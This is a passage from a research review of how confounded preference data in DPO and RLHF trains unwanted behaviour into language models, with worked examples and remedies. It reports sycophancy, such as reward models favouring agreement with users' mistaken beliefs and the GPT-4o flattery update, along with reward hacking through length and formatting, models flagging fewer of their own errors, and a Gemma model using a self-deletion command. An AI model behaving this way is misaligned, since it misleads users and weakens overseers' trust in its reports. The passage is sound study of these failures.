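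This part of the analysis concerns rater bias, because a reward model that fits every response perfectly cannot be confounded, but the covariance result applies wherever the reward came from. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses, because a person who holds a misconception may prefer the response that shares it.

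They added a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user, and public reward models scored them. Agreement had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether this gap predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training: they sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Taking more samples made agreement more common on prompts where the reward had favoured it and rarer on the others. Much of this follows from the mathematics, but they had measured the gap on a different model's responses, so the experiment also shows that the gap carries over between models.

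### What determines the size of the effect

The strength of the correlation affects both the first step and the speed of the correction. If calm and distressed replies committed equally often in the 1,000 pairs, the average difference in calm would be zero and the first step would not change calm's weight. In the version of the dataset where only 20 pairs separate calm from commitment, the optimal weight for calm is still zero, but after 50 steps the weight is about 0.62, compared with 0.02 in the original dataset. This slow correction may be one reason the reward models that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained on highly correlated features did poorly on conflicting pairs.

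Training also favours features that the network represents strongly. If commitment produced a signal half as large inside the network, its contribution to the reward would initially grow a quarter as fast. Calm would then peak at 0.38 instead of 0.26, and would still be at 0.32 after 20 steps instead of 0.12. Once an easy feature predicts a pair well, the factor 1 − σ(m) is small, so the model learns little about the harder feature from that pair. Tone may be easier for a network to represent than correctness, but this has to be measured for each model.

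Training the reward model for longer on data with overlap gives it more time to correct an early mistake. But if the mistake is still there when the language model is optimised against the reward, longer optimisation makes the unwanted behaviour more common.

A smaller penalty β increases the effect on the language model. If calm's weight settles at 0.49, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a calm reply over an otherwise equal distressed one by 2.7 when β is 0.5 and by about 134 when β is 0.1. In DPO, a lower β also slows progress towards that solution. With plain gradient descent and the same learning rate, the reward gaps grow 25 times more slowly when β is 0.1 than when it is 0.5. A short run may therefore stop near the top of the table, where calm has the most weight relative to commitment.

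## What confounded data has done to trained models

The calculations for calm and commitment show how training can lead a model to favour an unwanted feature, but only experiments can measure how much this changes the behaviour of real language models. The evidence that the data caused a change is strong if researchers changed only the preference pairs and the trained model changed too. It is moderate if they changed the pairs but something else could explain part of the result, and weak if they never varied the pairs or if different pairs gave the same result.

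### Planted preferences for lists and bold text

The clearest evidence comes from adding a known confound to data otherwise free of it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took pairs from UltraFeedback and removed those whose responses contained the format under study, either lists or bold text. They then added a few pairs in which both responses had the same text but only the chosen one had the format. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it, for each format, on 200 pairs whose responses differed only in formatting. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted version.

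| Planted pairs | Bold text preferred | Lists preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the smallest dose had a clear effect for lists but not for bold text.

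This is strong evidence that the pairs caused the preference, but the conditions favoured a large effect. After the removal, only the planted pairs varied in the planted format, so no other pairs offset them. In ordinary data, responses with lists sometimes lose, so 100 extra pairs would probably matter less. The planted pairs also resemble a rater bias more than a confound, because formatting was the only difference that could explain the label.

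Zhang and colleagues then used four reward models, including the one trained on clean data, to label responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DPO. All four resulting models used more bold text and more lists than the original. Planting a preference for bold text in the reward model's training data raised the use of bold text above the level reached with clean data, and planting preferences for both formats raised both.

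A further experiment compared ordinary DPO with two methods that keep sampling new responses from the model during training and scoring them with the reward model: iterative DPO, which repeats DPO in rounds, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Both increased the formatting more than ordinary DPO did, as one would expect if longer optimisation amplifies a flawed reward. But the iterative runs reset the reference model in every round, which lets a model drift further from its starting point, and PPO began with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, against 0.1 for DPO. These runs also had no clean reward model for comparison. They are therefore only moderate evidence that continued sampling itself caused the larger increase.

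Evidence is mixed on whether models learn confounds that nobody deliberately planted in their data. Zhang and colleagues counted six features in a public collection of 700,000 pairs: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". A reward model trained on that collection favoured the four features that were more common in chosen responses and penalised the two that were more common in rejected ones. Zephyr, a model trained by DPO on UltraFeedback, matched its data less closely. Its implicit reward favoured exclamation marks in 72% of test pairs, although they appeared in 22.5% of chosen responses and 24.0% of rejected ones. It also penalised bold text and emojis, which were slightly more common in chosen responses. A small imbalance in the data therefore does not reliably predict what a particular model has learned.

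### Planted shortcuts to the correct answer

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted true confounds, features that accompany the correct answer, in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses, and with KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Using three Llama models and nine planted patterns, they trained 162 models in total. The table shows average accuracy for five of the patterns at planted shares of 10% and 90%.

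| Task and planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a document: the answer comes late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
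| Questions on a document: the chosen reply is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

The largest drop in accuracy came from teaching models to reply "no answer", a form of noncommitment. Accuracy fell by almost 36 points with supervised fine-tuning and by 2.5 with DPO. With DPO, average accuracy fell by no more than 3 points for any of the nine patterns.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods can be relatively robust, especially in maths. Another explanation for their results is that DPO barely changed the models. The DPO models' accuracy on document questions was between 30.5% and 31.1% for all four patterns at the 10% level. DPO made one pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.000003, while supervised fine-tuning made three passes at a rate nearly seven times higher. The results don't include the models' scores before training, which would have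 shown how much DPO changed them.

Accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether a model learned the shortcut, because a model could start adding needless dates to its answers and still answer correctly. The tests used a wider range of questions than the training data but did not reverse the planted correlation. Moya and colleagues exposed the problem in their hotel experiments by reversing the correlation. The design isolates the effect of the data well, so the fall in "no answer" accuracy is strong evidence of a data effect. The small changes under DPO are weak evidence that DPO resists confounds.

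### Length

Concern about length grew after Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied PPO on three datasets (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023). WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to open questions, Stack contains votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains synthetic conversations in which instructions to the model determined which response was labelled better. PPO made responses longer on all three, and raised the average on WebGPT from 100 tokens to 230.

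When Singhal and colleagues compared the rewards of responses of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Responses on Stack were already close to the maximum length at the start.

They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on response length and was highest at a chosen target. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's.

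| Dataset | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward | Average tokens, learned reward | Average tokens, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 230 | 118 |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 257 | 252 |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 94 | 98 |

A reward that contained no information about quality thus reproduced almost all of the measured gains. The simulated annotators' preference for longer responses can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average length of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. Training on length with a penalty for departing from the reference model produced shorter responses with a higher win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers by adding description.

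The evidence so far doesn't show that the preference data caused the length bias. To test that, researchers removed pairs until, for any given difference in length, the chosen response was the longer one about as often as the shorter one. They then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
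| Correlation of reward with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of reward with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

The strongest evidence that the data affects the trained model comes from Stack. PPO with a reward model trained on length-balanced data produced responses of 148 tokens instead of 257, and annotators preferred them 57% of the time. Balancing also shrank the dataset, but a smaller dataset alone would not obviously remove the correlation with length. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing, so its lack of correlation with length may only mean that it had learned very little.

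On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so a simple imbalance in length was not its main cause. The reward model may have learned a feature that usually makes responses longer, such as detail, or it may have inherited a preference for length. The size of the imbalance was also a poor predictor of the correlation, since WebGPT had the smallest imbalance and the strongest correlation. These results are strong evidence for a data effect on one dataset and weak evidence on the other two.

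Later datasets still have this length imbalance. Zhang and colleagues found that preferred responses averaged 192 words in Chatbot Arena, compared with 160 for the others, and 198 compared with 175 in UltraFeedback. The gap was wider in GPT-4's judgments for the AlpacaEval benchmark, at 325 words compared with 239. But the larger Gemma experiment showed that such a gap does not always carry over to the trained model.

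### Attunement and persistence in counselling

The experiment closest to the problem of separating calm from commitment used simulated counsellors. In motivational interviewing, a counselling method for changing habits such as heavy drinking, clients often argue against change. The counsellor should acknowledge the client's view while keeping the possibility of change open, without either confronting the client or giving in and dropping the subject.

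Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, built several sets of DPO pairs from the same pool of good replies. In one set, all the rejected replies were confrontational, and in another, they all capitulated. Chosen and rejected replies differed in length by no more than 15%. A model judge then compared the trained model's replies with the original model's on goal persistence (which reply better kept the focus on the client's goal) and attunement (which better respected the client's autonomy). A win rate of 0.50 means no change.

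| Treatment of Qwen3-8B | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, confrontation rejected | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| DPO, half of each rejected | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| DPO, capitulation rejected | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Imitation of the good replies | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| An instruction in the prompt, no training | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Training on preference data that rejected confrontational replies made the model more attuned but less persistent. In one example, a client says that he has five or six beers over an evening. The original model points out that this can still be binge drinking. The trained model replies, "That's a good point", and drops the concern.

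Persistence fell in all nine training runs, three on each of three models, with average win rates between 0.38 and 0.40. Attunement rose less consistently, with win rates of 0.61 on Qwen3, 0.55 on Llama-3.1 and 0.51 on Qwen2.5, where the gain was negligible. On Qwen3, raising the share of confrontational replies among the rejected ones in five steps lowered persistence at every step, from 0.52 to 0.40.

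A yes-or-no audit for persistence would have missed this problem, because it would have found persistence in both replies of every pair. On a scale from 0 to 3, both good and confrontational replies had to score at least 2 for persistence, while attunement had to be at least 2 in good replies and at most 1 in confrontational ones. But confrontational replies also tend to push, and Chen and colleagues argue that the moves that push a client also keep the goal from being dropped. After training, the share of Qwen3's replies with directive phrases such as "you should" fell from 31.0% to 22.1%.

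Using capitulating replies as the rejected examples changed neither measure much, probably because the models seldom capitulated. Qwen3 capitulated in 8.5% of its sampled replies and was confrontational in 35%. When the model hardly ever writes the kind of reply being rejected, DPO can lower the loss by making those replies even rarer, with little effect on normal output. Chen and colleagues saw this when they used only scripted bad replies. The model learned to rank the pairs correctly, but its own replies stayed the same.

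The capitulation result is reasonably informative for Qwen3, which had 499 pairs, but not very informative for Qwen2.5 and Llama, which had only 20 and 47. Even so, Llama's goal persistence fell to 0.43, with 17 wins, 36 losses and 89 ties.

The experiment is strong evidence that the choice of rejected replies affected persistence, because the good replies came from the same pool. It is weaker evidence about why persistence fell, because imitating the good replies, with no rejected replies, lowered it at least as much. Something in the good replies may therefore have contributed. The prompt instruction raised attunement further with no reliable loss of persistence, which shows that the model could combine the two.

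Persistence is also hard to measure. Three people with counselling training agreed only slightly on it, with an average agreement score of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when they compared replies directly and picked a winner, their majority agreed with the judge about which reply was more persistent 76% of the time.

### Emotional tone

Rejecting something a model never does teaches it little, and the same problem arises when the wanted behaviour is missing. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (Kim and Khalid, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model to express a requested degree of emotion. The request included a number for valence, from −1 (very unpleasant) to +1 (very pleasant), and another for arousal, from calm to excited. The model wrote several replies, a separate scoring model estimated their emotional tone, and DPO trained the model to prefer replies closer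 to the request.

Kim and Khalid measured control by how much the tone changed per unit of change in the request, which they call gain. Perfect control would give a gain of 1. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. When asked for the maximum valence of 1, it produced about 0.19. The requests and results had a correlation of 0.94, so control would have looked excellent if judged by correlation.

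The preference pairs contained few strongly emotional replies, which is a failure of coverage rather than a confound. On average, the most emotional reply sampled for a prompt had a strength of only about 0.22 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. Spreading the requests evenly over the range raised the valence gain to 0.33, and sampling more replies, with more randomness, raised it to 0.40. Arousal hardly improved on Llama, where strongly aroused replies remained rare even with the new sampling.

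There is moderate evidence that the data limited the intensity. The full change altered the requests, the number of replies and the randomness together, and only the setting with a gain of 0.40 had more than one training run. A second scoring model confirmed the shortfall, but no human readers judged the replies.

Preference training can also remove emotion that should remain. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, trained models to summarise forum posts and news articles, and measured how much emotional tone varied between summaries. They report that this variance fell by 30–40% with PPO and 25–30% with DPO. Their results table gives wider ranges, 12–65% for PPO and 20–33% for DPO, depending on the penalty β. Three people who read 50 pairs of summaries also found that the ones from the model trained with reinforcement learning were more neutral.

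This is weak evidence about preference data, because they neither varied the preference pairs nor counted how often the chosen summary was the more neutral one. They mainly blame the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and credit it with about 82% of the pressure against emotional words. But their table splits the influence of each part of the objective separately. It shows that about 82% of the penalty's own influence was negative, not that the penalty supplied 82% of all the pressure.

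The explanation also conflicts with how the penalty works. The reference model had the most varied tone, with a variance of 0.210. A stronger penalty should keep the trained model closer to that figure, yet with PPO the variance fell from 0.184 at β = 0.05 to 0.073 at β = 0.2. In the counselling experiment, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.05 moved the model further from the original, as expected, with goal persistence falling to 0.26 and attunement rising to 0.73. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) reports the same loss of emotion in summaries and also attributes most of it to the penalty. The data's contribution will remain unknown until someone trains on pairs matched for emotional tone.

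Training for warmth can affect accuracy as well as tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that warmer models were less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 with the more cautious wording "can reduce accuracy" in its title. Summarizing the study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that warmer chatbots were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

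The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, so their data had no rejected responses. Their results show that training for one trait can change another, but are weak evidence about training on preference pairs. The two kinds of training can have quite different effects, as they did in the larger Gemma experiment.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Preference training may also make a model less likely to report its own mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B solve school mathematics problems and then check its own answers, ending each check with "PASS" or "FAIL". They trained one copy by DPO to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones, and another to prefer correct verdicts. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

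| Model | Problems solved | Own errors flagged | Correct answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 291 of 350 (83.1%) | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 39 of 291 (13.4%) |
| Trained on solutions | 303 of 350 (86.6%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) |
| Trained on verdicts | 209 of 250 (83.6%) | 19 of 41 (46.3%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) |

Both trained models flagged far fewer of their own errors. Each drop was more than 20 points, but the samples of errors are small, so the margin of error is about 19 points. The models also made different mistakes. If training on solutions removed the easiest errors, the rest may have been harder to spot.

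Nikazad and Ramanujan offer three possible explanations. DPO may make outputs less varied and more confident in general. Training on pairs that mark the chosen response as correct may make the model too confident about other answers. Low randomness in sampling may strengthen the effect. The third can't explain the drop on its own if all three models did their checking at the same randomness setting, as the described procedure implies.

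The model trained on verdicts said "FAIL" less often than the original model about both wrong and right answers. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well a checker tells right answers from wrong ones, separately from its general readiness to say "FAIL". It is 1.57 for the original model and 1.62 for the model trained on verdicts, which therefore told them apart about as well as before but was more likely to approve any answer. For the model trained on solutions, d′ is 1.14, a fall that could be due to chance in samples of this size.

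A confound could have produced this readiness to approve. The original model got most problems right, so "PASS" may have been the correct verdict in most of the training pairs, and the model could have learned to prefer the word itself. Counting the chosen verdicts would show whether this was possible, and training on equal numbers of chosen "PASS" and "FAIL" verdicts would test it. The study is weak evidence of a data effect, because two different sets of pairs lowered the flagging rate by about the same amount and it had no control arm with unrelated pairs.

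### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI published a longer account in May, *expanding on sycophancy*. It said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. In a post quoting the account, the software developer Simon Willison highlighted the company's belief that the changes had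 weakened "the influence of our primary reward signal" (Willison, 2025).

The thumbs data were one of several suspected contributors. If users approved more of flattering responses, this was mainly a rater bias. The data were also ratings of single responses, not preference pairs.

OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before release and got good results on their thumbs ratings, choices between responses and patterns of use. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, adds that some expert testers had found the model slightly "off" but had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy. Part of the user test measured the same immediate approval that the new reward signal encouraged, so that part was poorly suited to detecting the signal's side effects.

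The public evidence that the thumbs data caused the problem is weak. OpenAI based its explanation on an "early assessment" and published no comparison of the update trained with and without the new signal. Blank and colleagues, who reversed the labels on pairs from Olmo 3's dataset, provide much better evidence that preference data can cause sycophancy.

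## Building pairs that isolate the intended difference

A developer who finds a confound before training can change the data by selecting pairs, editing responses, adding new pairs or dropping all the rejected responses. Each option has drawbacks, and sometimes it introduces a new confound.

### Selecting pairs

The invented dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with one calm and one distressed reply. Only the calm reply commits to an answer in 500 pairs, only the distressed reply does in 100, and the two are equally committed in the other 400. A developer can match the pairs on commitment by keeping only those 400. The developer can instead balance the two directions by keeping all 100 pairs where only the distressed reply commits and a random 100 of the 500 where only the calm one does. This leaves 200 pairs, or 600 if the developer also keeps the 400 equally committed pairs.

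| Pairs kept | Number | Raters prefer the calm reply | Commitment imbalance if every calm reply is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 62% | 40 points |
| Equal in commitment | 400 | 50% | 0 |
| Unequal, 100 each way | 200 | 50% | 0 |
| Equal and balanced together | 600 | 50% | 0 |

The third column uses the raters' labels, and the last column uses labels based on tone, as in the distress arm of the Gemma 2 experiment. Each selection removes the confound under both kinds of label. But selection can't create a preference that the raters lack. These raters care only about commitment, so their labels on the 400 equal pairs are random, and a developer who wants calm responses has to label those pairs by tone.

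Deleting 400 redundant pairs only slightly reduces precision about calm. A regression on the raters' labels estimates calm's weight to within 0.16 using all 1,000 pairs, 0.17 using the 600 that remain, 0.20 using the 400 and 0.35 using the 200. The deletion mainly reduces precision about commitment, where the margin grows from 0.23 to 0.35 with the 600 pairs. Giving each of the 500 pairs one fifth of the normal weight, instead of deleting 400 of them, achieves the same balance and keeps every prompt.

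Matching leaves few pairs when there are several confounds. If 40% of pairs match on each of four unrelated features, only about 26 of 1,000 match on all four. Matching also depends on accurate measurement. The faulty scorer from the audit example labels one in five unequal pairs as equal, so its "equal" group has 520 pairs and still has a commitment imbalance of 15 points when every calm reply is chosen. The developer may also have matched on the wrong feature. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the length of the responses in RLCD, the reward model's scores remained almost as correlated with length as before.

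Even perfect matching controls only what the pairs reward. The model in the earlier example commits to an answer in 60% of its calm replies and 20% of its distressed ones, or 40% overall. If training on matched pairs makes every reply calm and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to 60%. A developer who needs this rate to stay constant therefore also has to measure it after training.

### Taking both responses from one model

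Matching responses controls only for the features someone has listed. Sampling both responses from the same model also reduces other differences, such as recurring phrases and formatting patterns.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared several ways of building preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts. They used DPO to train six models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on these pairs and counted how many of 100 harmful requests still succeeded. The safest models came from pairs in which a reward model had ranked the trained model's own responses. The least safe models came from pairs that always used a stronger model's response as the chosen one and the trained model's own as the rejected one. Models trained on the different kinds of pairs performed about equally well on general benchmarks.

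When GPT-4o's responses were automatically labelled as chosen, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could easily tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned GPT-4o's style rather than safety. However, comparing this setup with training on the model's own responses changes the labelling rule as well as the source of the responses. A fairer comparison uses a reward model to choose among responses from 6 or 11 models. Training on these pairs produced safer models than automatically choosing GPT-4o's responses did, but less safe ones than training on the model's own responses, which suggests that mixing sources causes some of the harm.

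The classifier is easy to run on other datasets, but how to interpret its result depends on the intended difference. If one response refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, the chosen and rejected responses should be easy to separate. Easy separation is more worrying when the intended difference is subtle.

### Scoring pairs by how much of their difference is useful

Several samples per prompt also give a developer a choice of pairs. Five replies make ten possible pairs, and one of them may differ in tone but match in commitment. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a general score for making this choice, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

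DCRM = (σ(r_Δ) − 0.5) / (e_Δ + p_Δ + 1).

Here r_Δ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The edit distance e_Δ is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one response into the other, and p_Δ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives the two responses. The numerator stands for the intended difference and the denominator for the total difference, so a high score means that much of what separates the responses is worth learning.

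Suppose one pair has a reward margin of 1, an edit distance of 80 and a log-probability difference of 19. Its DCRM is 0.231/100, or 0.0023. A second pair has twice the margin but an edit distance of 380, so its DCRM is 0.381/400, or 0.00095. The second pair scores lower because its larger margin comes with far more rewriting.

Huang and Goyal trained three small models on many datasets and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the improvement on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length. The correlation was 0.59, stronger than for any of DCRM's separate parts (−0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for the log-probability difference and 0.43 for the reward margin). The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, which scored 12.6% before training, on three of the datasets.

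| Source of the pairs | Edit distance | DCRM (× 100,000) | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2's own responses, ranked by a reward model | 427 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| One from Gemma 2 and one from Mistral, ranked by a reward model | 542 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| The same responses, with Gemma 2's always chosen | 542 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

In the last dataset, chosen responses had more emojis, and the model trained on it picked up this kind of stylistic difference. Training on the same dataset also lowered Llama-3.2-1B's win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%.

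Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to choose new pairs from the existing responses. For Llama-3.2, the win rate after training rose from 22.8% to 24.8% with its own responses and from 20.0% to 24.5% with those from Gemma and Mistral. The win rate hardly changed for Llama-2 with its own responses. Leaving the reward margin out of the formula cut Llama-2's win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%, because pairs were then chosen only for similarity, and the model could learn little from near-identical responses.

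DCRM has two weaknesses. It counts any difference that the reward model scores highly as a wanted one, so a bias in that model raises the DCRM score. It also assumes that a small edit introduces few unwanted differences, although changing only a few words can turn "the answer is C" into "I can't settle on an answer". A developer should therefore match the pairs on the known confounds first, then use DCRM to choose among those that remain.

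### Revising one response to make the other

A developer can revise one response to make the other instead of searching for two similar responses. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues describe a version of this method in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, which they call CLAIR, for contrastive learning from AI revisions. The model to be trained answers a prompt, and a stronger model makes small improvements to the answer. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one.

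Creating one response by editing the other may help because the DPO loss depends on the difference between their log-probabilities. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The tokens before the first edit are the same in both responses, so their contributions cancel. Later shared words don't cancel exactly, because they follow different text, but more of the training signal comes from the edits than it would with two independent answers.

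D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built CLAIR pairs for 32,000 prompts by having GPT-4-turbo revise answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared these with pairs of Llama's own answers ranked by GPT-4-turbo, and with pairs that matched Llama's answer with one GPT-4-turbo wrote independently. They trained with DPO, which controls only the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and with APO-zero, a loss that explicitly pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The table shows the change in accuracy on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Each cell gives the change for the best of 18 checkpoints, then the mean change across all 18, in percentage points.

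| Pairs | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | +0.6, −1.7 | +5.1, +2.8 | +7.7, +2.9 | +6.0, +4.4 |
| Llama's own answers, ranked | +4.0, +0.6 | +5.2, +2.7 | +4.7, 0.0 | +5.4, +2.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo's answer always chosen | −5.0, −6.9 | −3.1, −4.4 | −1.7, −2.7 | −4.9, −12.0 |

The headline gain of 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo, comes from the best checkpoint of the best combination. With ordinary DPO, training on the revisions did no better than training on rankings of Llama's own answers, and did worse on the June version. A developer who plans to use DPO therefore has little evidence that CLAIR beats the simpler method.

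The comparison with GPT-4-turbo's independent answers is stronger evidence for small edits. GPT-4-turbo produced every chosen response in both datasets, but the dataset of small edits improved Llama and the dataset of independent answers harmed it. Training Llama to imitate the independent answers, without any rejected responses, raised its mean score on both versions, so the answers themselves were not the problem. The harm came from contrasting them with Llama's answers, probably because the two differed in many irrelevant ways.

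CLAIR still has a built-in confound. GPT-4-turbo edited every chosen response and no rejected one, so any consistent pattern in its edits predicts the label. The edits also aimed to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together, so they did not isolate one feature. Llama's responses became 966 characters longer on average after training with CLAIR and DPO, compared with 341 characters longer after training on its own ranked answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the revising model not to add length, which would address that pattern but leave any unnoticed ones in place.

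A more general remedy is to edit chosen and rejected replies equally often, so signs of editing no longer predict the label. The reviser could remove the distress from half of the distressed replies, so that the edited reply is the chosen one, and add distress to half of the calm replies, so that the edited reply is the rejected one. Sending both replies through the reviser, as RATE does, has a similar purpose. Either approach roughly doubles the checking.

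Edits can also supply pairs in which the exaggerated version always loses, but these risk the overcorrection described earlier.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Editing and matching both need a suspect. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, instead try to weaken every feature that has nothing to do with the prompt. Their method, robust reward model training, starts from a causal graph with these arrows:

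(X, Y₁, Y₂) → S → C and (Y₁, Y₂) → A.

X is the prompt, Y₁ and Y₂ are the two responses, and C is the label. S is how much better one response serves the prompt than the other. A stands for artifacts, such as length or bold text, that are visible without the prompt. If S and A always vary together, as correctness and length did earlier, we cannot tell from the data whether there is also an arrow from A to C.

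Liu and colleagues break this link by combining each prompt's two responses with the four responses to two other randomly chosen prompts. These six responses form 15 possible pairs, all shown with the original prompt.

| Responses in the pair | Pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own two responses | 1 | Original label |
| One of its own and one borrowed | 8 | Its own response wins |
| Two borrowed | 6 | Tie |

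Suppose bold text appears in 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones. In the eight mixed pairs, half of the winning responses were originally chosen and half were originally rejected, so 50% have bold text. The same is true of the losing responses. The ties favour neither response. Across all 15 pairs, the imbalance therefore falls from 20 percentage points to 1.3, without anyone having to identify bold text as a problem. The ties also discourage reliance on artifacts, as tie training does.

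Most of these new pairs are too easy, since an answer about cooking is obviously wrong for a question about tax. Liu and colleagues kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. The dataset still grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The filter also favoured pairs that contradict the ordinary model's biases. Chosen responses had been longer than rejected ones on average, but they became slightly shorter.

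Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The biggest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to label pairs for DPO. Labels from the new one raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5%, but the unadjusted rate only from 41.1% to 43.3%. Responses shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723, so most of the length-adjusted gain came from winning about as often with shorter responses. In another test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. The new reward model was less biased toward that phrase than the ordinary one.

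The experiment has no control that adds the same number of difficult pairs without borrowing responses, so extra training may explain part of the improvement. The label for mixed pairs also assumes that even a rejected response is acceptable for its own prompt, which is doubtful when that response is dangerous.

The method has a more basic flaw when applied to the Gemma problem, because it treats calmness, which is visible without the prompt, as an artifact. The new pairs would often label a distressed reply to the right question as better than a calm reply to the wrong one, which would dilute the preference for calmness that the developer wants. Borrowing responses also does little to remove agreement with the user, because agreement depends on the prompt. The method suits developers who want to reward relevance or following instructions.

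### Training without rejected responses

A developer can also train on good responses alone, without pairs. Consistency training uses the model's own responses to clean prompts and teaches it to respond the same way to difficult versions of those prompts. Gautam and colleagues applied this to Gemma-3-27B. They collected conversations in which the model had become highly frustrated after repeated rejections, and used each conversation as the input. The target was the model's own reply to the original question without the rejections, sometimes after another model had adjusted its tone. They needed only one pass over 1,868 such examples, mixed with ordinary instructions.

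In a post on the same experiment, Shah, one of the researchers, reports that frustration over 20 turns of rejection fell by 86%. At turn 20, none of the trained model's replies were highly frustrated, on either maths puzzles or everyday requests. When given a command to delete itself, the original model used it in 42–47% of conversations and the trained model in at most 2%. The control trained on ordinary instructions used it in 9–18%, which suggests that much of the improvement did not require the special targets.

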